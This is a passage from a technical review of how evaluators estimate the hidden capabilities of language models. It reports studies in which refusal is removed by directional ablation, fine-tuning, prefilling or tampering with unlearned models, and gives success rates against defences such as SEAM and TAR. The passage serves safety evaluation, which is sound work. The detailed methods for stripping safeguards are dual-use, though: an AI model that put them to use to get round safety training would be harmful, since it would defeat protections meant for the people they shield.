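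The router's preference for an expert on harmful prompts poorly predicted whether that expert's direction would work. *RARE* (2026) found that the choice of experts varied much more between different requests than between refusing and complying with the same request, which may explain this. An evaluator should therefore start with the residual stream instead of searching for "refusal experts".

Marbut and colleagues expect their results to hold for full-size models, but they didn't have the computing power to check. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well directional ablation removes refusals from a mixture-of-experts model as large as DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2.5, or from a frontier reasoning model of any design. Dahlke and colleagues (2025) changed DeepSeek-R1's behaviour by forcing or suppressing particular experts rather than removing a direction. The tools described earlier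 can already reach activations in open models of this size, so outsiders could measure this without a developer's permission.

### Training that resists ablation

Developers can also train a model so that removing one direction leaves its refusals largely intact. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that removing one direction works because most refusals are short and formulaic, which concentrates the refusal signal in that direction. They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 harmful prompts, each paired with a longer reply that gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined the request and explained why. The training data also included 5,711 harmless examples, which helped the models stay useful.

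The table shows what happened when the researchers removed a refusal direction from the weights of the ordinary models and the models with this extra training. The MMLU columns give the trained model's score on academic questions before and after the edit.

| Model | Ordinary model: refusals after the edit | Trained model: refusals after the edit | Trained model: MMLU before | Trained model: MMLU after |
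|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6 | 54.4 |

The edit left most refusals in place and, in two of the three models, lowered the MMLU score by about five points. An evaluator who tested only the edited version of either of those two would still get refusals and would underestimate what the original model knew. The refusal figures may be somewhat too high, because the judge counted any reply it considered safe as a refusal, and 11% of the edited Llama-2's replies were incoherent.

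The models' activations fit the idea that the training spreads refusal across more than one direction. The edit reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 38% in the ordinary Qwen 2.5 1.5B but by only 13% in the trained version, so the trained model could still tell the two groups apart.

Brugere and colleagues take a different approach. Their training makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the direction that ablation would remove, while further training terms preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers. They measure the separation between the groups as

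d = (difference between the average z values)² / (sum of the two variances)

In the earlier two-number example, the averages were 6.4 and 1.4. If z has a variance of 1 in each group, d is 25/2, or 12.5. If training moves the averages to 4.1 and 3.7, d falls to 0.08. A request's position along the direction then gives almost no information about which group it belongs to, so the model's refusals must depend on something else. Brugere and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their method had the best average score among seven defences, based on both the quality of replies and resistance to attack.

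An evaluator can calculate d if the interface returns z for each prompt. If d is very low, ablation probably won't work, but a high d doesn't guarantee that it will, because extended-refusal training can make a model resist ablation while leaving the groups well separated.

These defences mainly protect models with published weights, which anyone can edit. A closed model could also resist ablation, even if its developer never intended it to. If Abu Shairah and colleagues are right about short refusals, a developer who trains a model to explain its refusals because users prefer that may also make refusal harder to remove. Outside evaluators may not know how a closed model was trained to refuse, so they should ask the developer.

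When ablation fails on such a model, the evaluator learns almost nothing about its ability. Based on the figures for the ordinary Llama-2, an edit would leave about 25 of the 120 refused tasks unanswered, so the possible scores would span 12.5 points. Based on those for the trained version, about 111 tasks would remain unanswered and the possible scores would span 55.5 points, even if the two models knew the same things. The evaluator should report the wider range and ask the developer for a helpful-only model.

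## Telling recovered ability from mere compliance and from damage

A model's score can be misleading even after an edit stops it from refusing. Suppose the edited model attempts all 200 tasks in the running example and is graded correct on 100. If the edit damaged skills that the model had, 50% is too low. It may also be too high, because a lenient grader may accept compliant but wrong answers, and an evaluator who removes refusals through extra training may teach the model part of what the test should measure.

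### Willing models that fail

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite 70 safe pieces of Python code, each with a particular security flaw. Twenty were longer web applications and 50 short snippets. The researchers removed several refusal directions from each model's weights and ran every version three times. Three analysis tools searched the results for the flaw, and two of the researchers checked everything a tool flagged.

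| Model | Code | Refusals before the edit | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Web applications | 0.0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3B | Snippets | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B | Web applications | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7B | Snippets | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14B | Web applications | 100.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| 14B | Snippets | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

After the edit, no model refused more than 1.7% of either set. The 14B model, which had looked completely incapable, was very good at the task. The 3B model had hardly refused anything before the edit, and it was still poor at the task afterward. It often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed an unrelated part of the function. Judged by refusals alone, all three edited models would look equally dangerous.

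The 7B model's results give some evidence on q, the success rate on refused tasks. Before the edit, it attempted the web application tasks in only 16 of 60 runs and succeeded in 13 of those (81%). After the edit, it succeeded in 54 of 60 runs (90%). The tasks it had refused were apparently no harder for it than the others. Epifantsev and colleagues found the same with multiple-choice questions.

The same model also shows a hint of damage. Before the edit, it refused seven of the 150 snippet tasks and succeeded on 141 of the other 143. Afterwards, it attempted all 150 and failed 16. Even if those 16 include all seven tasks it had previously refused, it failed at least nine of the others, up from two. Success varied a good deal between runs, so chance may explain some of this.

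### Five measures in one test

Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, measured five things for each edit: how often the model refused security tasks, how often it attempted them, how well it did on them, how well it did on general tasks, and how often it complied with harmful requests outside the test's scope, which they call unsafe compliance.

Their main test had 60 prompts. Thirty were defensive security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code or working out what a software patch fixes. Twenty were general tasks, including arithmetic and logic, and ten were harmful requests. They used three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives averages over the three models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

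| Condition | Security refusals | Security score | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Told that the test is authorised | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Random direction removed | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Harmless direction removed | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Refusal direction from topic-matched prompts removed | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
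| Four refusal directions removed (rank 4) | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on general examples only | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction raised the security score by only 0.04, and removing a random direction raised it by 0.01. Both edits reduced security refusals to 0.11, and so did telling the models that the test was authorised. But removing the refusal direction raised compliance with the harmful requests from 3 of 30 to 14 of 30, while removing a random direction had no effect on compliance.

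These results show that an edit can make a model much more compliant without making it noticeably better at a task. They are weaker evidence that ablation fails to uncover hidden ability, because the models refused only 17% of the security tasks before the edit, which left little to uncover. Isaac and Gervais also edited only one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues edited all of them.

A company that wants a model for security work would see the rise in unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 as a drawback, while someone measuring dangerous capabilities would see it as a sign that the edit works. The rank-4 edit looks better to the company, with a score of 0.51 and no rise in unsafe compliance, but it may have left in place the refusals that an evaluator wants to remove. The unsafe compliance measure also doesn't test skill, since it counts any reply that avoids refusal phrases and contains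 procedural language.

The results also differed between runs, which the averages don't show. In a pilot with 26 of the prompts, removing the refusal direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models, from 0.51 to 0.39, from 0.60 to 0.50 and from 0.61 to 0.53. The score of a fourth model, SmolLM2 360M, rose from 0.29 to 0.32. Random directions sometimes did as well as the refusal direction. With all 60 prompts, the scores of the two larger Qwen models rose, from 0.53 to 0.59 and from 0.39 to 0.54. The smallest must have lost about 0.09 for the average to come out at 0.50.

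The unedited 3B model scored 0.61 in the pilot and 0.39 in the full test, so the choice of tasks mattered more than the edit. When the researchers repeated the full test on the 1.5B model with three random seeds, the model scored 0.46 without the edit and 0.47 with it.

### How much the fine-tuning taught

Fine-tuning on security tasks produced the only large gain, from 0.46 to 0.87. Isaac and Gervais fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on 240 security examples that didn't include the test tasks.

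Removing outright refusals can explain less than half of this gain. The unedited models averaged 0.46 and refused 17% of the security tasks, so full marks on every refused task would have raised their average to at most 0.46 + 0.17 = 0.63. At least 0.24 of the 0.41 gain came from better answers to tasks the models were already attempting, unless many of those attempts were disguised refusals.

Some of the improvement may be stylistic. The score is the share of required concepts that an answer mentions, so a model can raise it by learning which points a good answer usually covers. Fine-tuning on 480 general examples raised the general score from 0.74 to 0.88, and such small models probably didn't learn much arithmetic or logic from those. On a stricter test of four code repairs, which the researchers checked by running the code, the 1.5B model passed only one before fine-tuning and two after.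 It refused none of them either time.

Isaac and Gervais also fine-tuned the models specifically to suppress refusals, which gave the same score of 0.87. But that training also used 240 security examples, so we can't tell whether removing refusals or teaching security produced the score. Bowen and colleagues' experiment separates the two better, because their 55 harmful examples greatly reduced refusals without raising accuracy.

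*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to distinguish teaching a new ability from bringing out an existing one. Without such a test, 0.87 is a fair estimate of what these models can do after fine-tuning on 240 demonstrations, but it would be a poor estimate of what refusal had been hiding. The ability after fine-tuning still matters if attackers can fine-tune the models too.

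### What each pattern allows an evaluator to claim

Isaac and Gervais set out rules for interpreting results like these. In the table, "general score" is their measure of retained ability.

| Pattern after the edit | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| Refusals fall, task score stays the same | The edit reduced refusals |
| Refusals fall, task score rises, general score holds | The model became more useful on the authorised tasks |
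| Refusals fall, general score falls | Refusal and skill may be entangled |
| Refusals fall, unsafe compliance rises | The model became easier to misuse |
| Prompting and editing give different results | Changing the input and changing the model have distinct effects |
| A random direction does as well | The evidence doesn't validate the refusal direction |

One edit can match several rows. Removing the single refusal direction clearly matches the fourth row, but its effect on the security score is close to the last row, because removing a random direction gave nearly as good a score. The random-direction control therefore supports the claim that the refusal direction governs refusal of harmful requests, but undermines the claim that removing it uncovered security skill.

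The rules include no thresholds for how large a change must be to count. An evaluator should set them before seeing the scores, because otherwise they could call a rise of 0.04 either "the same" or "higher".

### How much damage ablation does

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing refusal changed scores on most benchmarks little, and several later results agree. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction changed MMLU scores by at most 2.1 points in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while removing a random direction changed them by at most 0.6. In Young's 2026 study of 42 edited models, drawn from older and newer releases, each model's average change across five benchmarks ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9.

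However, MMLU is only a multiple-choice test, and performance on longer tasks can drop much more. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), an earlier comparison of editing tools, gives these results for Yi-1.5-9B.

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K (grade-school maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| Edited with ErisForge | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| Edited with DECCP | 67.3 | 72.4 |
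| Edited with Heretic | 66.5 | 52.1 |

Heretic lowered the model's maths score by almost 19 points but its MMLU score by less than two. The other two tools did little harm, so the loss came from Heretic's method of removing refusals and wasn't inevitable. Each result comes from a single run, but 19 points is far more than the sampling error of about 1.3.

The 2026 study contains a worse case, a variant of the edit correcting for the normalisation step that weakens weight edits in Gemma models. This variant reduced Gemma 4 31B's refusals by a further 20 percentage points, so an evaluator who saw only the refusal rate would have preferred it. But the model's average score ended up 21.4 points below the unedited model's, and its score on HumanEval, a test of Python programming, fell by 53 points.

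Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found mixed changes in MMLU accuracy and in how closely the wording of replies to everyday requests matched reference answers. They tested three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One was the ordinary model, and the other two had extra training, called SEAM and TAR, meant to stop fine-tuning from undoing refusals.

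| Version | MMLU: before → after the edit | Match with reference answers: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0 → 67.0 | 31.6 → 34.5 |
| SEAM | 63.0 → 61.5 | 31.3 → 35.1 |
| TAR | 47.4 → 48.4 | 28.9 → 21.6 |

Three of the six scores fell and three rose, and the two measures moved in opposite directions in every version. Kuo and colleagues suggest that safety training can damage a model, in which case an edit that undoes the training may improve it. The TAR figures fit only part of this explanation, because TAR training had lowered the model's MMLU score by about 20 points and removing the refusal direction recovered only one.

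### Why a refusal direction may carry other skills

*Surgical Refusal Ablation* (Cristofano, 2026) suggests that the damage occurs because the refusal direction, calculated as the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, also captures grammar, style and subject matter. Removing the direction therefore disturbs these too.

To test for such overlap, Cristofano built separate directions for logic, maths, coding and several features of style, each from two sets of about 10 to 15 prompts. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the raw refusal direction had a similarity of about −0.22 with logic and 0.18 with coding. The proposed remedy finds the weighted sum of these directions that best matches the raw difference D, and subtracts it:

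D_clean = D − (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K)

where each a is a skill or style direction and each w its weight. In Qwen3-VL-4B, ablating either the raw or the cleaned direction reduced refusals from 84% to zero. Cristofano then measured the KL divergence, which shows how far the edited model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's and is zero when they are identical. It was 2.088 with the raw direction and 0.044 with the cleaned one.

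The overlaps look too small to explain much damage by themselves. As shown earlier, removing a direction leaves 1 − c² of a signal along another direction with similarity c. For logic, c is 0.22, so about 95% of the signal remains. The skill and style directions together accounted for only about 3.5% of the variation in the raw refusal direction.

A small overlap can still matter if activations lie far from zero along the refusal direction. Ablation moves an activation by −z along v, and therefore by −cz along the logic direction. With z = 10 and c = −0.22, every activation shifts by 2.2 along the logic direction, whether or not the task involves logic. Setting the refusal component to a reference value instead of zero would avoid most of this shift on harmless prompts. Cristofano's method also returns to prompts that the model still refuses and adjusts the strength of the edit at each layer,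 so the cleaning may not be the only cause of its results.

A large KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean lost skill, either. Carleo and colleagues' edited models had divergences of 1.4 to 1.6, yet the two larger ones succeeded at about 90% of their tasks or more. In Young's 2026 study, divergence at the first token of the reply did not correlate with changes in benchmark scores, but Young had chosen edits that kept it at 0.1 or below, so this result is little evidence about a divergence of 2. The score changes did correlate moderately with how well the edited model predicted the original's complete answers.

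Cristofano tested how well the models predicted maths and coding text, but didn't measure accuracy on any task. Those tests compared the cleaned edit with the unedited model and left out the raw edit. The paper gives a good reason to try cleaning a direction, but it doesn't establish that ordinary ablation makes models worse at logic or code.

On this evidence, removing refusal typically does little damage to a model's performance on short tests. That may not hold for a new model, a new editing method or a long task, so evaluators need to measure the damage each time.

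### Control directions

The usual control is to ablate a random direction, but this may disturb the model too little for a fair comparison. A random direction typically carries about 1/√d of the length of a d-dimensional activation, which is 1.6% for Llama 3.1 8B (d = 4,096). On questions this model usually refused, its activations had an alignment of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, so ablating that direction removes about seven times as much of their length.

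A stricter control moves the activation just as far, but in a random direction u at right angles to v:

r′ = r − (v · r) u

If scores fall equally under this edit and under ablation, the size of the disturbance is probably the cause. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) describes similar precautions for its controls. When the researchers added vectors, they scaled the random ones to match the others. Before removing a random direction, they checked that its similarity to the direction they were testing was below 0.03.

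One random direction isn't enough as a control. When Isaac and Gervais removed random directions at five different layers of the 1.5B model, the security score ranged from 0.43 to 0.68. Removing the refusal direction gave scores of 0.46 to 0.64, which fall within that range. An evaluator could instead test 19 random directions alongside the refusal direction. If removing the refusal direction had no more effect than removing a random one, it would have only a one in 20 chance of producing the highest score.

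### Harmless tasks of equal difficulty

The tasks that the model attempted before the edit provide a direct measure of damage. In the running example, the unedited model attempted 80 tasks and solved 56. Suppose the edited model solves only 49 of those 80, and 63 of the 120 that the original refused. The edited model's total is 112 out of 200, or 56%. Using the original model's results on the 80 tasks it attempted raises the total to 56 + 63 = 119, or 59.5%. The edit also seems to have reduced the model's successes on those 80 tasks by one eighth, from 56 to 49. If it had the same effect on the refused tasks, an undamaged model would have solved 63 / (7/8) = 72 of them, which raises the estimate to 56 + 72 = 128 out of 200, or 64%.

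The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of damage, and a drop of seven successes in 80 tasks could be chance. Harmless tasks help because the evaluator can use many more of them. With 1,000 tasks, the margin of error on the drop would be about four percentage points, compared with about 14 with 80 tasks.

The harmless tasks have to resemble the hazardous ones in difficulty, length and form. MMLU, for example, would have missed nearly all of Yi-1.5-9B's loss in maths. For a test of planning dangerous laboratory work, a good match would be planning equally long and intricate work with harmless materials. The original model must also attempt the harmless tasks, because refusals would again distort the comparison.

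### Several strengths of edit

An evaluator can vary the strength of an ablation by multiplying the part it removes by a number α:

r′ = r − α(v · r) v

Isaac and Gervais tried five values of the edit's strength, α, on the 1.5B model with 26 prompts, including six harmful requests. At α = 0 the edit changes nothing, at α = 1 it is ordinary ablation, and at α = 2 it reverses the activation's component along v.

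| α | Harmful requests refused | Unsafe compliance | Security score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 1.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

At α = 1 the model still refused four of the six harmful requests, so testing only that strength would have suggested that the edit barely worked. At α = 1.5 it refused none of them and its general score held steady. At α = 2 it still refused none, but its general score dipped and unsafe compliance fell, which may mean its replies had begun to deteriorate. A capability estimate is more believable if it stays about the same over a range of strengths where refusals are rare and scores on harmless tasks are steady.

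The evaluator should choose the strength using prompts separate from the test prompts. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 combinations of layer and strength, and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. This got past 73% of the SEAM model's refusals on one test set. A single combination chosen in advance on other prompts got past 58%, and one picked at random got past 4%. Trying every combination makes sense for an attacker who needs one useful answer, but it would inflate an evaluator's score.

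### Graders who check whether answers are right

Automatic labels become less reliable after an edit. In Young's 2026 study, agreement between a search for refusal phrases and a language-model judge fell from 0.73 to 0.40 after the edit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phrase searches can err in either direction. Khindkar and Povarova's search counted deflections as answers. In the 2025 comparison, a phrase search counted 72% of 900 replies as answers, while a trained classifier counted 96%. The gap arose mainly because the edited models kept their safety warnings while answering, and the search counted those replies as refusals.

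Neither method tests whether an answer is correct. An evaluator can check code by running it or searching it for the relevant flaw, but even specialised tools disagree. Carleo and colleagues used three tools on 630 outputs from the edited models. At least one tool flagged 473 of the outputs, but all three flagged the same output in only 71 cases. The two human graders initially agreed with each other about 90% of the time. They didn't examine the 157 outputs that no tool flagged, and any successes among those count as failures in the results.

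Experts with a marking scheme should grade laboratory plans and other open-ended work. They should see replies from the original, edited and control runs in mixed order, without knowing which is which, so that they don't mistake a confident tone for skill. They also need complete answers. In Young's 2026 study, 66% of the replies that weren't refusals reached the 512-token limit. That is enough text to show that a model is complying, but often too little to show whether it would have got the answer right.

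## How much higher the estimate goes than with prompting

Removing refusal can raise a model's compliance rate, its accuracy, or the product of the two. In the studies that measured all three, compliance rose greatly compared with plain requests, accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, and the product rose because compliance did. The gain over good jailbreak prompts is bound to be smaller, but there is little direct evidence of its size.

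### The gain over plain requests

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) present free software that removes refusals from open models and tests the models before and after. They applied it to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. To measure compliance, they had a language model write dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and kept 1,111 after a safety classifier screened out the safe ones. They used StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, to determine whether each reply complied. They measured accuracy on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the quality of ordinary answers on 100 trivia questions.

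The table shows the biology results before and after ablation, in percent. The product column is compliance multiplied by accuracy, which Dombrowski and colleagues call "effective dangerous capabilities".

| Model | Compliance | WMDP biology accuracy | Product | Trivia answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 → 67 | 57 → 56 | 1 → 38 | 80 → 81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 → 85 | 66 → 66 | 2 → 56 | 89 → 87 |
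| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 → 98 | 73 → 74 | 0 → 73 | 93 → 92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39 → 100 | 83 → 82 | 32 → 82 | 96 → 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 → 99 | 82 → 82 | 15 → 81 | 97 → 98 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75 → 92 | 67 → 65 | 50 → 60 | 87 → 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 → 99 | 75 → 74 | 32 → 73 | 93 → 93 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20 → 100 | 81 → 81 | 16 → 81 | 95 → 94 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21 → 98 | 84 → 84 | 18 → 82 | 97 → 97 |

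Dombrowski and colleagues summarise the Llama results as compliance typically below 5% before removal and up to 95% after. Compliance started that low in the three smallest Llama models and in Llama 3.1 405B, which complied with 3% of the biology questions. The two 70B models and all the Qwen models complied far more often before removal.

Accuracy changed by at most two points in any of the nine models, and the same is true for chemistry and cybersecurity. This shows that ablation didn't damage the models' recall. The researchers scored whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, even when its most likely reply was a refusal. Refusal therefore couldn't lower the original scores, so the test couldn't have shown that ablation uncovered knowledge. An evaluator who could only query the models could have obtained much the same accuracy figures by asking the multiple-choice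 questions, since models rarely refuse them.

Fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers also left accuracy almost unchanged in the Llama models, but it typically lowered the quality of trivia answers by 10 to 30 points. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 93% to 70%, and its compliance was 73%, compared with 98% for the ablated version. For these models, ablation removed refusals more effectively and did less damage to performance.

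The researchers could not ablate the 405B model because their software didn't support models spread over several machines or stored at reduced precision, and the full-precision model was too big for their eight processors. They did fine-tune a reduced-precision copy, which raised its compliance with biology questions from 3% to 80% and left its accuracy at 85%. Ablation also failed on the smallest Qwen model, where no direction lowered refusals without changing answers to harmless questions.

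Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between the original and edited models widens with model size. In the Qwen models it grows from 10 points at 1.5B to 65 at 72B. More than half of that growth comes from the larger original models refusing more, which lowers their product from 50% to 18%. The rest comes from the edited models' product rising from 60% to 82%, so the wider gap only partly reflects greater ability. Among the ablated Llama models the gap peaks at 8B, because the original 70B models refused less.

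### What the product leaves out

The product is meant to estimate the share of dangerous questions that a model would both attempt and answer correctly. It corresponds to the first term, a·s, in the earlier formula, p = a·s + (1 − a)·q. But a is measured on dangerous open-ended questions and s on harmless multiple-choice ones. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product would be too high if a model is less accurate on the dangerous questions it attempts than on the harmless ones.

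Guessing inflates it too. A model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score about 25%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share it knows is

(accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

Correcting for guessing lowers the ablated Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy from 56% to 41% and the product from 38% to 28%. The ablated Qwen 2.5 72B loses only about five points, from 82% to 77%, so guessing inflates the scores of weak models most.

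Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gives a rough idea of how large the error can be. For chemistry, multiplying its compliance (92%) by its accuracy (52%) gives 48%, about three times the 15% they measured directly on open-ended requests. They distrusted the direct measurement, but a difference this large is hard to ignore.

Dombrowski and colleagues used the product because they knew of no set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one would be risky. A government institute with a secret test and its own graders could measure the share of correct answers directly, without using the product.

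Choosing attack settings for compliance alone can also destroy the ability an evaluator wants to measure. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models and tried 40 settings for each pairing. With the full fine-tuning setting that made Qwen3-8B's replies look most harmful, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, fell from 59% to 18%. Their measure of harm, StrongREJECT, may not reflect this loss because it rates how specific and convincing a reply is, and a confident wrong answer can be both. To limit the loss, they considered only settings that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth.

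An evaluator choosing the strength of an ablation could use the same rule. MMLU-Pro alone would be an imperfect safeguard, although Hossain and colleagues found that when the MMLU-Pro score fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction-following, conversation, maths and coding each fell by at least as much in 79–89% of cases.

### Edits against prompts

The table shows gains over an unedited model that received each dangerous question in plain words, with no prompting to get around refusals. In the running example, plain requests gave a score of 28%, and the jailbreak prompt with a 30% tax raised this to 52.5%. Suppose an edit leaves only two of the 200 tasks refused and does no damage, and the model is as good at the refused tasks as at the others. The score would be about 69.5%, which is 41.5 points above plain requests but 17 points above the jailbreak prompt. A helpful-only model of the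 same ability would do just as well.

Several 2026 papers measure ablation without comparing it with prompting. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that ablation doubled vulnerability to plainly worded harmful prompts in all twelve models tested. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares ablation with two kinds of harmful training. Hossain and colleagues' study includes only attacks that alter the model's weights or activations.

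Kuo and colleagues come closest, comparing ablation with prefilling on the same models and requests. Prefilling means writing the first words of the model's reply, in this case a cheerful agreement to help, and letting the model continue. An evaluator can do this through an ordinary query interface if the developer permits it. For two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful reply in each of three public sets of harmful requests. SEAM is one of the defences against fine-tuning described earlier.

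| Version and test set | Plain request | Prefilling | Ablation, best of 96 settings | Ablation, one setting chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, BeaverTails | 13 | 20 | 85 | not reported |
| Ordinary, AdvBench | 5 | 10 | 97 | not reported |
| Ordinary, HarmBench | 7 | 11 | 97 | not reported |
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2 | 6 | 73 | 58 |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0 | 7 | 96 | 84 |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1 | 10 | 93 | 8 |

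The comparison that makes ablation look far better than prefilling was uneven. Ablation had 96 attempts per request, while prefilling had one, with a fixed sentence that nobody had tuned. When limited to a single setting chosen on other prompts, ablation still did much better on two of the SEAM test sets. On HarmBench it did slightly worse than prefilling and needed five settings to reach 90%.

Combining the two methods can also produce a higher rate than either alone. On the BeaverTails requests, the ordinary Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful replies 37% of the time with prefilling, 59% with ablation and 89% with both. At 8B, where ablation alone reached 85%, adding prefilling raised the rate by one point. An evaluator with access to a model's internals should therefore try prompts on the edited model too, as long as the original gets the same prompts.

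Stronger prompts narrow the difference between ablation and prompting. Arditi and colleagues found that ablation clearly beat the prompt-rewriting method PAIR on the Qwen models but lost to it on the two larger Llama 2 models with their default system prompt. Neither they nor Kuo and colleagues graded whether the dangerous answers were correct. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 test that compares ablation with strong jailbreak prompts on the same model and tasks and grades the answers.

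### Prompts and tampering with graded answers

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, February 2025) did grade answers, but on models whose knowledge was hidden by unlearning rather than refusal. The researchers took Llama 3 8B and applied eight unlearning methods meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

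They attacked every version in eleven ways. Five changed only the input. One of these used a handwritten prompt, and the other four searched automatically for text to add. The remaining six, which they call tampering attacks, changed the model itself. Two altered activations, one deleted the least important 15% of the weights, and three used fine-tuning. Each attack had to use the same text or model change for every question, so it couldn't succeed by forcing the right letter one question at a time.

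The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology, where guessing scores 25%. For each unlearning method, it shows the version that best combined forgetting with general ability.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Unlearned with ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned with RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
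| Unlearned with TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. An evaluator using only prompts would have measured the RMU model's accuracy at 34% or less, but tampering could raise it to 57%. Across all eight methods, the best tampering attack beat the best input attack by 7 to 40 points. TAR was the most resistant, but the TAR model had also lost much of its basic fluency.

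These gains can't be used to estimate how much removing refusal would add. The ordinary Llama 3 8B is the closest model in the table to one that has the knowledge but declines some requests. The best prompt raised its score by five points and the best tampering attack by one, but the multiple-choice test contained almost nothing for it to refuse.

The comparison also gives prompting an advantage, because the two most effective input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, need the model's gradients. An evaluator who could only query the model might have scored lower than the table shows.

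### Fine-tuning did most of the work

An evaluator who can edit activations but can't fine-tune the model should not expect to reach the 57%. Che and colleagues found fine-tuning especially effective. It recovered more than 30 points for every unlearning method that had left the model generally usable, which is about as much as the RMU model's entire rise.

Some of these runs used biology papers on the topics that unlearning had targeted, so they might have taught the model something. But a single training step on 64 biology texts on other topics raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model.

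The two activation attacks worked quite differently from directional ablation. Every test question followed the same opening line introducing multiple-choice questions about biology. The researchers trained a small change to the numbers representing that line, either where the tokens first enter the model or at layer 5, until the model did better on 64 practice questions. This training requires gradients, which are not among the five operations set out earlier for a remote interface. It took about 600 forward passes and 600 backward passes, while GCG took at least 5,120 forward passes.

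Che and colleagues grouped the eleven attacks by which models they worked on. The activation attacks resembled the input attacks more than the two main kinds of fine-tuning resembled each other, so activation attacks probably reached knowledge in much the same way as prompts did. Hossain and colleagues also found that an activation attack of this kind was comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning averaged 0.82 across all 21 models on their 0-to-1 harm scale.

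Editing activations can still work well against refusal. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, ablation got Llama 3.1 8B to comply more often than fine-tuning did. Evaluators can expect much less from activation edits against unlearning, because the trained attacks had to find a change that would restore suppressed knowledge, whereas ablation removes a refusal that researchers have already located.

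### Anticipating prompts that nobody has tried

A score obtained by prompting may be too low because the evaluator didn't find the best prompt, and someone else may find it after release. Che and colleagues therefore asked whether tampering results could predict how well future attacks would work, using the five input attacks as stand-ins.

Fine-tuning rarely underestimated what input attacks could recover. The better of its two main kinds, LoRA and full fine-tuning, recovered at least as much as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an attack that the researchers defending the models hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

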